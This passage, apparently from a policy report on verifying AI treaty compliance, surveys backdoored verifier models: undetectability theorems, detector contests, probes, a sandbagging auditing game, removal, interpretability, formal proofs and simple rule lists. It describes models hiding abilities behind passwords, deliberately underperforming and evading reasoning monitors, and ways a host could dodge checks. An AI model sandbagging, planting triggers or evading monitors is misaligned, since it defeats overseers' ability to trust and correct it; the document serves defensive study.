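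The black-box theorem also implies that, without the key, even someone who reads the whole rigged model cannot find a single input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The white-box rules are weaker in this respect, because anyone with one triggered input and its ordinary version can work out how to trigger the rule on other inputs.

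### Do the theorems cover a large language model?

A verifier that outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant" is a classifier, so the black-box theorem applies to it even if it has a billion parameters. An inspector therefore cannot rule out a hidden rule by testing alone. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this kind of rule from someone who reads the weights, though they thought it might be possible in some cases.

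The white-box theorems cover networks with one hidden layer that keeps its random values. These are much simpler than large language models, which have many layers, all adjusted by training. The 2022 paper calls the white-box result a proof of concept and leaves open whether such a rule could survive further training.

Theorists have since turned to larger networks. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a paper titled *Statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks*. The title suggests a stronger guarantee for networks with more layers, because in cryptography "statistically" usually means that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. However, the deep networks in that paper may not be language models.

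*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a result in the inspector's favour for the case where an author can influence training only through the labels on the training examples. If training installs a rule from those examples, the training process has learned the rule from them, so anyone else with as many labelled examples could run the same process and learn it too. The author therefore cannot use this method to install a rule that is too hard to learn from such examples.

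Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The rule author's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the key was simple, but both stayed at chance when the key was cryptographically hard.

This result is of limited use to an inspector because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that trigger the rule, and a dishonest host would withhold them. The result is about reconstructing a rule from examples, not discovering that a model has one. It also doesn't cover an author who sets the weights directly or chooses the random numbers used in training, and a host that trained the verifier alone could do both.

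The parties could block some of these routes by training the model together. Each would choose a random number and give the other its hash. They would then reveal the numbers and add them. Neither could control the total, which would supply all the randomness for training. Each party could then repeat the training and check that it got the same weights. This would defeat the white-box constructions of 2022, which require the author to tamper with the random numbers.

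But a host could still place a rule in the training data, which may be too large for anyone to read in full. Goldwasser and colleagues add that checks on the training process work best when the outside party supplies only computing power. These checks are much harder to apply when that party also supplies the expertise, because the client then has no agreed method to check against.

### What a clean result is worth between rivals

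An inspector needs evidence that any hidden rule in the verifier would show up on inspection. Without it, a failed search says little.

Suppose the inspector thinks there is an even chance that the host has rigged the model. The inspector has a scanner that finds 88 percent of rigged models and never flags a clean one. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that the model is rigged falls to

0.5 × 0.12 / (0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.11

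or 11 percent, which is a large improvement. But this assumes that the host chose its rule in the same way as the researchers who measured the scanner's success rate. A state would look for a rule that the scanner misses. If there is a 90 percent chance that a cheating host would find one, the scanner misses 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 91.2 percent of rigged models. A clean scan then reduces the inspector's suspicion only from 50 percent to 48 percent.

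The scan would be more useful to a company worried about criminals who reuse published methods. Between rival states, it also gives an honest host no way to prove that its model is clean.

### Detectors tested on thousands of models

The largest set of detection experiments comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. The evaluators made 19,264 models, including image classifiers, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters, and about half of the models had hidden rules. They gave research teams some of the models, labelled to show which had hidden rules, then ran the teams' detectors on models the teams had never seen.

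The detectors mostly used one of two methods:

- Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and worked well on small models, but in large ones the traces of a rule become too faint.
- Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the rule. It takes far more computing but did better as the models grew.

In a 2024 round on language models, four teams each had a detector that ranked every rigged model above every clean one. The evaluators then tried these detectors on 12 models whose rules fired less reliably, at most 95 percent of the time. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing.

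The perfect scores also came from easy conditions. The withheld set had only 12 models, and teams could submit a new detector about twice a day and see its score. Teams received labelled examples from the same round, so they knew roughly what to look for, and the triggers in the text rounds were words or short phrases. The evaluators had made all the rigged language models by altering existing ones. Reese and colleagues say this made detection significantly easier, because a detector could look for odd changes from the original.

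The evaluators made the rounds harder over time, but their goal was to measure the detectors, while a hostile state would try to defeat them. The evaluators did little work on more advanced hidden rules, including cryptographic ones.

False alarms were a problem throughout. A model can learn a mistaken shortcut from its data, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can flag it as a deliberate rule. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and note that an attacker could exploit them too, so the inspector would have good reason to reject a verifier with such a flaw, whether or not the host had planted it. But if the inspector found the flaw after the verifier had passed the host's data, the host could plausibly call it an accident.

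### Newer methods for language models

A scanner that Microsoft published in 2026 had some of the best results on language models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 rigged models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, so a one-billion-parameter verifier would be within that range. But with only 13 clean models, the actual rate of false alarms could be as high as about 20 percent.

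These rules made the model produce fixed text. On a harder type, which made the model write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most, but not all, of six models. This seems to have been a test against known types of rule, and the success rate could be much lower against an author who had studied the scanner. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of protection but cannot certify a large frontier model.

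Examiners may also find clues to a trigger without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that searches for related inputs. One test model repeated a hostile sentence whenever a prompt began with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top results were phrases such as "you are now deployed". None of them set off the rule, but an examiner could have used them to narrow the search.

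The test models dated from 2024, so their makers could not have designed them to defeat this method. Their triggers also had recognisable meanings (another trigger used lines from *Romeo and Juliet*). A random 64-bit number has no related phrases, so the examiner would probably learn much less from this kind of search.

A barrier might also detect the rule when it activates. A probe is a simple formula that computes a score from a model's internal numbers, in this case for whether a hidden rule is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one set of experiments in which probes ranked inputs that would trigger a rule above ordinary inputs more than 99 percent of the time. Some of these probes worked without any information about the trigger. A barrier could run a probe beside the verifier and withhold the verdict when the score is high.

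TrojAI's probes were less consistent, even though the evaluators used the actual triggers to build them. When a rule made the model respond immediately after the trigger, the best probe ranked triggered inputs correctly 99.8 percent of the time on average. When the response could come later, the average fell to 86.5 percent. A host that knew about the probe could look for a rule the probe detected poorly.

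### When the author tries to win

The UK AI Security Institute ran a contest that came closer to the situation between rivals (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five language models, and another had to work out which were "sandbagging", or hiding their abilities. Two of the models, both based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the first team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team.

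The format came from a 2025 game by Marks and others, in which teams searched a model for an undisclosed objective. Taylor and colleagues made false alarms more likely by letting the people who made the models design the harmless decoys.

The examiners knew what kind of behaviour to look for. They had 160 person-hours to investigate and a weaker model, which they knew to be harmless, for comparison. They could read the models' answers, try different prompts, and use probes. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two rigged models and flagging all three harmless ones.

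They then had another 80 person-hours and were allowed to train the models further. This time they got two right, compared with an average of two and a half expected from tossing a coin for each model.

The game used only five models and one team of examiners, so it cannot give reliable error rates. But it shows that experts who know what they are looking for can fail when a model's makers want them to. The decoys worked partly by setting off the probes, which suggests that a probe in a barrier could also raise false alarms.

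These examiners had an easier task than a treaty inspector would in one respect. The rigged models did badly whenever the password was missing, so the examiners could see the poor performance throughout the tests, although they could not easily tell it from a real lack of ability. A rigged verifier, by contrast, would give correct verdicts until the host used the trigger.

### Can the parties remove a rule they cannot find?

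Further training was more useful for removing the behaviour than for detecting it. Taylor and colleagues found that training on one correct answer to a test question restored both rigged models' full performance. This works because the training corrects a mistake the model is making. But a rigged verifier already answers ordinary cases correctly, so more ordinary examples may leave its hidden rule intact.

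Other evidence on removing hidden rules is mixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that ordinary safety training does not reliably remove them, but that a more specialised form worked better in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. In theory, an author can also protect a rule from removal by training, because the 2022 theorems include a proof that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same answers but standard further training leaves it unchanged.

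In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a different approach that can remove even undetectable rules. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

The idea is easiest to see with a program that adds numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99. Suppose it gives wrong answers to a random 15 percent of sums, and you want to know 37 + 45. Instead of asking directly, you pick a random number, say 81, and ask the program for three other sums:

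37 + 81 = 18  
45 − 81 = 64  
18 + 64 = 82

The 81 cancels out, so 82 is the right answer if the program got all three sums right, which happens about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If you repeat the process with 201 different random numbers and take the most common answer, it will be wrong less than one time in a thousand, even if you don't know which sums the program gets wrong.

The method guarantees that a model's cleaned answers will be essentially the same as those of a clean model the defender would have accepted, whatever rule the original contained. The defender needs only the model's answers, not its weights. But the guarantee holds only for tasks where the defender can work out the right answer to one question from the answers to random other questions.

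Goldwasser and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that this is possible when the true answers are close to one of three types of function:

- linear functions, where the answer changes in a straight line with the inputs
- polynomials, which also allow powers and products of the inputs
- "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees.

For a linear function, the method picks two random points in line with the input, runs the model on them, and extends the line to get the answer. It repeats this several times and takes the median. Extending the line magnifies any errors. In the basic version, a function with 1,000 input variables requires the original model's errors to be 20,000 times smaller than the error allowed in the result, so to get answers within 0.1, the model has to be accurate to within 0.000005 on nearly all inputs. A second version magnifies errors less, but assumes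 the noise in the true answers is harmless.

Nobody has shown that the verdicts in an AI agreement have this kind of structure. Changing a few lines of code can turn a weather simulation into a training run, and there is no obvious way to judge one program by combining verdicts on random others. The proofs also assume that the attacker does not control the mix of cases or their correct answers, but in an inspection the host may have written all the code and documents the verifier reads.

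Randomised smoothing has fewer requirements. It runs the model on many slightly altered copies of the input and averages the results, so that a small trigger loses its effect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that this can work if the defender knows how large a change the trigger makes. But an author who knows how much the defender will alter the input can prepare a larger trigger. The 2024 paper says that smoothing is not an effective defence against a malicious author, who can also corrupt the model's answers to all the nearby inputs.

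If a removal method suited the task, both parties could probably accept the procedure. The defender in the 2024 paper decides alone what counts as a clean model, whereas rivals would first have to agree on this. Each might also suspect the other of using the cleaning step to plant a hidden rule. But the cleaning program could be short enough for both to read, and they could generate its random numbers together, run it separately, and check that their results matched.

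The parties would still have to retest the cleaned verifier, because cleaning might have changed its accuracy. The host would care most about extra false alarms, and the inspector about missed violations.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe their 2024 results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work on real models. So far, the proofs cover tasks where a fairly simple formula or a shallow decision tree closely approximates the right answers. People can often read rules like these directly, so the parties might not need a large neural network for such tasks.

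## Can the weights be explained or proved correct?

A detector can flag a suspicious model without showing how the model works. Some researchers try to go further by explaining what the weights compute or proving that a model never breaks a stated rule. If either approach succeeded, the inspector would no longer have to guess at triggers.

Authentication sets a demanding standard for both explanation and proof. Someone who has read the Apple IIe program can predict what it will do with any spectrum, including one that nobody has measured. An explanation of a verifier model would have to cover every set of code and documents that the parties allow it to read. Explaining a thousand verdicts is not enough, because a host that wants to cheat will submit material that those explanations don't cover.

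### Tracing one answer through a model

The units of a language model are hard to interpret one at a time because most respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a second network that imitates the first but has many more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often matches something a person can name, such as a city or a rhyme. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

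Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. In one example, the model had to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The researchers worked in three steps:

1. They found the active features, including groups for Dallas, Texas and capital cities.
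2. They calculated how strongly each feature influenced the others and the answer. The resulting graph ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin.
3. They changed these features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing Texas with California produced "Sacramento".

The third step is needed because the graph describes the imitation, which might reach the same answer in a different way.

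This is much more than anyone could learn by reading parameters, but it is far from a full explanation. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even the examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Where the imitation differs from the original, they add a correction that nobody can interpret. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words. A verifier checking for a disguised training run has to connect pieces of code that may be thousands of lines apart, so attention could be a large part of what an inspector wants explained.

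Each graph also covers only one prompt. A trained researcher usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, so a team could trace a thousand test cases in 1,000 to 2,000 hours, plus time for follow-up experiments, which a treaty organisation could manage. But a graph shows only active features, and the features that respond to a trigger would normally be inactive in a case without one, so the inspector could trace a thousand ordinary verdicts correctly and never see the hidden rule.

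The method sometimes finds a secret without the trigger. Lindsey and colleagues also examined a model trained to have a hidden goal, of the kind used in auditing games, and found that features related to the goal were active in every conversation. A hidden rule in a verifier might leave no such trace, because it would stay inactive until the trigger arrives. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very likely miss important safety-relevant computation, and that finding no problem should lower suspicion only slightly.

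### Words a model is ready to produce

A newer method from Anthropic turns a model's internal numbers into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the numbers at one layer affects the model's output, both immediately and later in the text. They average this effect over a thousand prompts. Leaving out some rescaling, the scores for a new input are

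word scores = W × J × h

where h is the list of internal numbers at one point in the text, J is the average effect of those numbers on the final layer, and W is the model's own table for turning final-layer numbers into word scores. The top of the list shows which words the model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them.

When one model read code containing a bug, words about the bug appeared on the list, although nobody had pointed it out. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". A verifier that passed a violation on purpose might produce similar words, so the method would be useful to an inspector. Each party could run it on its own copy of the verifier, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* works through a small example on an open model.

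The list might also contain no suspicious words. Gurnee and colleagues describe the method as approximate and incomplete. In its basic form it finds only concepts that match a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. More importantly, most of the model's features lie outside the part the method can read. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model struggled with complex reasoning but still wrote fluently and made simple inferences. According to Anthropic's summary, the model also does not need that part to recall simple facts. A rule that links one number to the answer "compliant" is about as simple as recalling a fact, so it could work without putting any suspicious words on the list.

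Developers can also change the list through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared on the list even when nobody interrupted it. The model's behaviour also improved, so this does not show that a developer could produce an honest-looking list for a dishonest model, though a host would have good reason to try.

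### Can the inspector rely on written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A verifier could do the same, and people can read English far more easily than weights.

However, the inspector could not read this reasoning during a real inspection, because it would describe the host's code. A second model inside the barrier could read it, but the parties would then have to authenticate that model too. The inspector could read the reasoning only for its own test cases. This would help find ordinary faults, such as a verifier that flagged a training run only because a file was named "train".

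The text may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a target answer, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it. Someone who read only the written steps could have mistaken them for a real calculation.

Newer models have not made this kind of evidence more reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reports that monitorability was lower than for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning. Astra had more control over its reasoning text and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks.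 OpenAI called the decrease in monitorability "substantial" in the model's system card, according to The Stack. OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo.

OpenAI stresses that these results come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol did. This is somewhat reassuring for a company monitoring its own model, but much less so for an inspector, because a host that rigged a verifier would also train it to write innocent-looking reasoning. The adversarial tests are therefore the relevant ones for an inspector.

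OpenAI found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking reasoning, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Recognising a trigger is one such task. The company concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

### Proving a property for every input

Like tests, explanations of selected cases cover only the inputs someone examined. In formal verification, the parties instead state a property that should hold for a whole range of inputs, and a program tries to prove that no input in the range violates it.

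Suppose a tiny verifier reads one number, x, the traffic between groups of chips as a multiple of the agreed limit. It has two units and shows "not compliant" when its score is above zero:

unit 1 = max(0, x)  
unit 2 = max(0, x − 2)  
score = 2 × unit 1 − unit 2 − 2

The score is above zero whenever x is above 1, so this network works. The inspector wants a proof that it flags all traffic between two and five times the limit:

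score > 0 for every x from 2 to 5

Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many values between 2 and 5. The prover instead computes the lowest and highest values each unit could have, then uses them to bound the score.

| Range of x | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 2 to 5 | 0 to 3 | −1 to 8 |
| 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 4 |
| 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 7 |

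The first attempt fails because the lowest possible score appears to be −1. That figure combines the lowest value of unit 1, at x = 2, with the highest value of unit 2, at x = 5, but x can't be 2 and 5 at once. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) notes that such loose bounds can lead to "stupid mistakes", though the approach works well in practice. One remedy is to split the range in two. The score is at least 1 in both halves, so the network flags every value from 2 to 5.

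The proof would also exclude a hidden rule within that range. If the host had rigged the network to pass traffic of exactly 3.14159265 times the limit, a test with random values would almost certainly miss it. But the property would then be false, so no correct proof of it could exist.

The prover may have to consider two cases, zero and above zero, for each unit that could be either, so the number of combinations can double with each such unit. With 50 of these units, there are up to 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. Provers avoid most of them by calculating tighter bounds, but some proofs still take too long.

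### How large a network can the provers handle?

Researchers compare their provers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows how many cases the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled in some of the tests, either by proving the property or by finding an input that violates it.

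| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Limited changes to an image's pixels do not change its label | 18 of 18 |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changing every colour value by up to 1/255 does not change the label | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ten rules about which turn to advise | 186 of 186 |
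| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box of 30 numbers gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |

Large language models are transformers, and the two vision transformers in the table are more than 13,000 times smaller than a billion-parameter verifier, although VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, is only about seven times smaller. The vision transformers' makers had reduced them to two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify. A test of image generators also included transformers, in networks with at least 500,000 parameters, but those networks take only five numbers as input. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases. Those results are hard to assess because the team that designed the test, which also built α,β-CROWN, left out most cases where the property was false, so the test might not expose a tool that reports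 false proofs. ACT gave ten wrong answers in other tests.

One test that resembles the search for a hidden rule used networks of 1.7 million parameters, with planted violations that ordinary search methods struggle to find. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 53 of the 60 cases, finding a violation in 39 of them, and gave no wrong answers. The winning tool answered 59 correctly and one incorrectly. Provers can therefore find a good deal of deliberately hidden misbehaviour in networks of this size, provided someone has stated exactly which property to check.

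The parties would also have to trust the prover. Even the winner made one mistake, and another tool, NeuralSAT, made 94. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, wrote Vibecheck over two months, so its human developers may not know every line. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions could require each tool to output a proof that a small, simple program can check, regardless of how the tool found it. Rival states could then use any prover they liked and agree only on the checking program.

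Rounding leaves another gap, because many provers assume exact arithmetic. A verifier that used only integers could avoid this gap if the prover modelled its integer arithmetic exactly.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Explanation and proof can help each other. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) studpies small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. The simplest way to prove how accurate such a model is would be to run it on every list. This is manageable for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, since there are only 64⁴, or about 17 million, of them. But there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible documents of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, which is far too many to test.

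An explanation of the model can reduce the checking a proof requires. If researchers know that the model gives more attention to larger numbers, a proof might check pairs of numbers instead of whole lists, and there are only 4,096 pairs. Gross and colleagues found that the better they understood the model, the shorter they could make the proof. They could also judge an explanation by the accuracy it allowed them to prove.

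*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a checking program that takes the weights and an explanation, then returns an accuracy the model is guaranteed to reach. A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee but does not make it false. The host could therefore write the explanation without the inspector having to believe it. This would be useful between rivals, though Gross and colleagues were not concerned with that use.

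So far, researchers have shown this only on very simple models. Those in the 2024 paper had one layer and lacked several standard parts of a language model. The main obstacle in that paper was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation leaves out small parts of the calculation that look like noise, and the proof must cover the worst case, in which they all push the result in the wrong direction. For example, if 100 leftover parts can each change a score by 0.1, together they could change it by 10, although random pushes would usually add up to about 1. If the right answer leads by 3, the model will nearly always be right, but the proof fails. The errors grow in models with more layers.

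Gross and colleagues suggest settling for a guarantee about typical cases. That may be enough for a developer, but not for an inspector, because whatever remains unexplained is an obvious place for a host to hide a rule. Even a strict guarantee of 99.9 percent accuracy would leave room for a hidden rule, since its trigger needs only a tiny share of the inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* names two later works that use the method (Wu and others, 2024; Jaburi and others, 2025). No one appears to have produced such a proof for a billion-parameter language model.

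### Two different obstacles

These proofs may well become easier to compute. Researchers are trying to spread the calculation over many chips, as in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but the proofs can still take a long time. When the proposer of one competition test tried 60,000 proofs on networks trained this way, about 5 percent were unfinished after 1,000 seconds each. Other researchers try to limit the probability of a bad output, as in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). Such a limit would have to be extraordinarily low to exclude a 64-bit trigger. In October 2026, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* still described an urgent need for principled ways to verify language models.

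Even with faster computers, someone would still have to specify what to prove. In the traffic example, the property was a simple inequality. The collision-avoidance networks take only five numbers describing the aircraft's state as input, so engineers could write down ten rules for the networks to follow. For an image, a person supplies the correct label, and the proof shows that the network still gives that label when the image changes slightly. In all these cases, someone could say exactly which outputs were wrong.

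For the sentence classifiers, the property to be proved is about meaning. One classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers took each such question, generated variations with the same meaning, and used a language model to turn every version into a point with 30 coordinates. They then drew the smallest box containing all these points and used the provers to check whether every point in the box got the right label. The winning tool settled all 1,080 cases, proving the property in 418 and finding a violation in 662.

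Even the 418 proofs cover boxes of numbers rather than meanings. A rewording that nobody generated could fall outside the boxes, and some points inside them may match no sentence, or a sentence with a different meaning. The proofs also leave out the much larger language model that turned the sentences into numbers, and an opponent could look for a new wording that this model places outside the boxes.

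A property such as "this code is a disguised training run" is harder still. To prove that a verifier always catches one, the parties would need an exact description of every program that counts. A simple description would also cover some genuine weather models, and each exception to it would give the host a new disguise to try. The parties could not use a second neural network as the definition either, because they would then have to authenticate that network. And if they did manage to write an exact definition, an ordinary program might be able to apply it, and they might not need a verifier model. (The exception is a definition that is exact but too slow to apply directly.)

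The parties could still prove narrower properties, such as that replacing any 64-bit number in the host's code with another leaves the verifier's verdict unchanged. A proof would rule out every trigger that consists of a single such number. This property compares runs of the same network, which the competition's old format for stating properties could not do but the new one, introduced in 2026, can. The winning tool settled all 200 cases in the four tests that used only the new format, though two of those tests, based on the collision-avoidance networks, used very small models.

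But some numbers should change the verdict. If a number in the code sets how many values the program adjusts, the difference between 100 and 100 billion may be the best evidence of a training run. The parties would have to exempt such numbers, and to choose them they would have to work out what each number does in code that the inspector cannot see. The host could also base a trigger on something the property doesn't mention, such as the order of the functions or the wording of comments.

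## What is lost with a verifier small enough to inspect?

The right property is much easier to state when a verifier's input is a few measurements rather than someone's source code. The parties could therefore agree to replace the billion-parameter model with a verifier that people can follow from input to verdict. What they lose depends on how small the verifier has to be and which questions it has to answer.

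The table lists the main candidates, starting with the easiest to inspect.

| Verifier | What a person can check | Questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | The whole rule, by hand | Is one measured quantity above an agreed limit? |
| Rule list or short decision tree | Every path to a verdict | Does a record of measurements fit an agreed description? |
| Small network with proofs | That stated properties hold for every input | Do several measurements together look like training? |
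| Weight-sparse transformer | The parts of the network behind simple behaviours | So far, only simple questions about short pieces of code |
| Compact language model | Its hash and its test results, but not its reasoning | Questions about text or code, with more errors than a large model |

A threshold rule does not need a computer. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof-of-concept nuclear barrier built from separate analog components. A beam of neutrons passes through the inspected object, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies. Earlier versions of this method recorded the whole spectrum, but the new circuit counts only the neutrons in chosen energy windows. Because the circuit itself does the analysis, an inspector can trace each step from one component to the next. The equivalent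 for an AI agreement might be a meter on a network cable that turns on a red light when traffic exceeds the limit.

### A rule list at work

A rule list is a series of conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that applies decides the verdict. (A decision tree is similar, but each answer can lead to a different next question.) Here is an invented list for deciding whether a job at a data centre broke a ban on large training runs:

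1. If the job used fewer than 10²⁴ operations, show "compliant".
2. Otherwise, if traffic between groups of chips never exceeded 125 kilobytes per second, show "compliant".
3. Otherwise, if the job rewrote a file larger than 10 gigabytes at least once a day, show "not compliant".
4. Otherwise, show "compliant".

Rule 2 is there because chips that train a model together have to share updates. Rule 3 is there because developers save the weights regularly in case the machines crash.

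An inspector can check this list completely. It has three yes-or-no questions, so there are only eight combinations of answers to try, and its four lines are too short to contain a hidden 64-bit trigger.

Suppose the barrier receives accurate records of three jobs. Each job ran on 2,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| | Job A | Job B | Job C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 60 days | 60 days | 5 days |
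| Most operations possible | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 1.04 × 10²⁵ | 8.64 × 10²³ |
| Peak traffic between groups | 2 GB per second | 2 GB per second | 2 GB per second |
| Large file rewritten | 200 GB, every 6 hours | 200 GB, every 6 hours | 200 GB, every 6 hours |
| Verdict | Not compliant | Not compliant | Compliant |
| What the job really was | A training run | A weather simulation | One twelfth of a training run |

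The list classifies job A correctly. It wrongly flags job B, because a long weather simulation also saves its progress. It misses the violation in job C, where the host has divided a training run like job A into twelve five-day jobs, each starting from the weights that the previous job saved. Dividing the run adds less than 20 minutes to its 60 days, because each of the eleven handovers loads 200 gigabytes at 2 gigabytes per second, which takes 100 seconds.

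The parties could add a rule that treats two jobs as one if the second starts from a file the first wrote. The host could then encrypt the weights between jobs so the files no longer match. An engineer who read the host's code would see that each job began by decrypting the previous job's output, but the rule list takes only the record as input.

### Does a simple rule have to be less accurate?

The best-known argument for simple rules comes from decisions about people. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that courts and hospitals should use models that are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. She argues that simple models often do about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables in which every column has a clear meaning, and she disputes the common belief that interpretable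 models must be less accurate. A plausible reason is that if many models fit the data about equally well, at least one of them may well be simple.

Rudin also proposed a rule, restated in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. A treaty could adopt the same rule. Anyone who wanted a large neural verifier would then have to show that no short list of conditions had similar accuracy.

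Her argument probably holds for workload records. A neural network given the record of job C would do no better than the rule list, because an honest five-day simulation could produce exactly the same record. The loss comes from reducing the evidence to a few columns, which leaves out the information that would expose the host. After that reduction, using a simple model may lose very little more.

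For text and code, someone has to produce the columns first. Word counts are easy to produce but, like a list of forbidden words, are a poor guide to what a document teaches. A column headed "teaches weapons design: yes or no" would make the final rule trivial, but a person or a language model would have to read the document to fill it in. If a language model does it, the parties have to authenticate that model, however simple the final rule is. Rudin does not limit her case to tables, since her examples of where interpretable models might replace black boxes include computer vision. But recognising an object in a picture is a different task from working out what an unfamiliar program is for, especially when its author is trying to disguise its purpose.

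### Networks that read a few measurements

Some patterns across several measurements are hard to write as a list. For instance, training and simulation might differ in how traffic, power use and memory use rise and fall together. A network with a few thousand parameters could learn such a pattern, and existing provers can handle networks of that size if someone states the property to prove.

Suppose a small network scores a job on five measurements, and a higher value of each is more suspicious. If every multiplier in the network is zero or positive, a rise in any measurement can never lower the score. An inspector could confirm this with a short program that checks for negative multipliers. The host then couldn't hide a trigger at one exact value, because a network that flags a job with twice the permitted traffic must also flag the same job with any higher traffic. But such a network cannot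 learn that a middling value is the most suspicious one, and it would still pass job C, for the same reason as the rule list.

*Development of an Ideal Observer that Incorporates Nuisance Parameters* (2016) mentions decision trees and neural networks as options for recognising nuclear treaty items, but develops a different classifier that processes detected particles one at a time to avoid building up a picture of the secret object. According to the paper, a neural network can't work this way because every unit applies a nonlinear step to its combined input. The machine would have to collect the data first, and would then need an information barrier to protect it. Because the paper aimed to do without a barrier, it doesn't show how well a trained network would perform inside one.

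### Transformers with most of their weights removed

OpenAI researchers have trained language models that people can partly read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections for a reader to trace.

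The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its answers, freezing every removed part at its average value. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit for the same task in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

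In one task, the model had to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit had 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit responded to any opening quotation mark, and another was positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text, where the model produced the matching mark.

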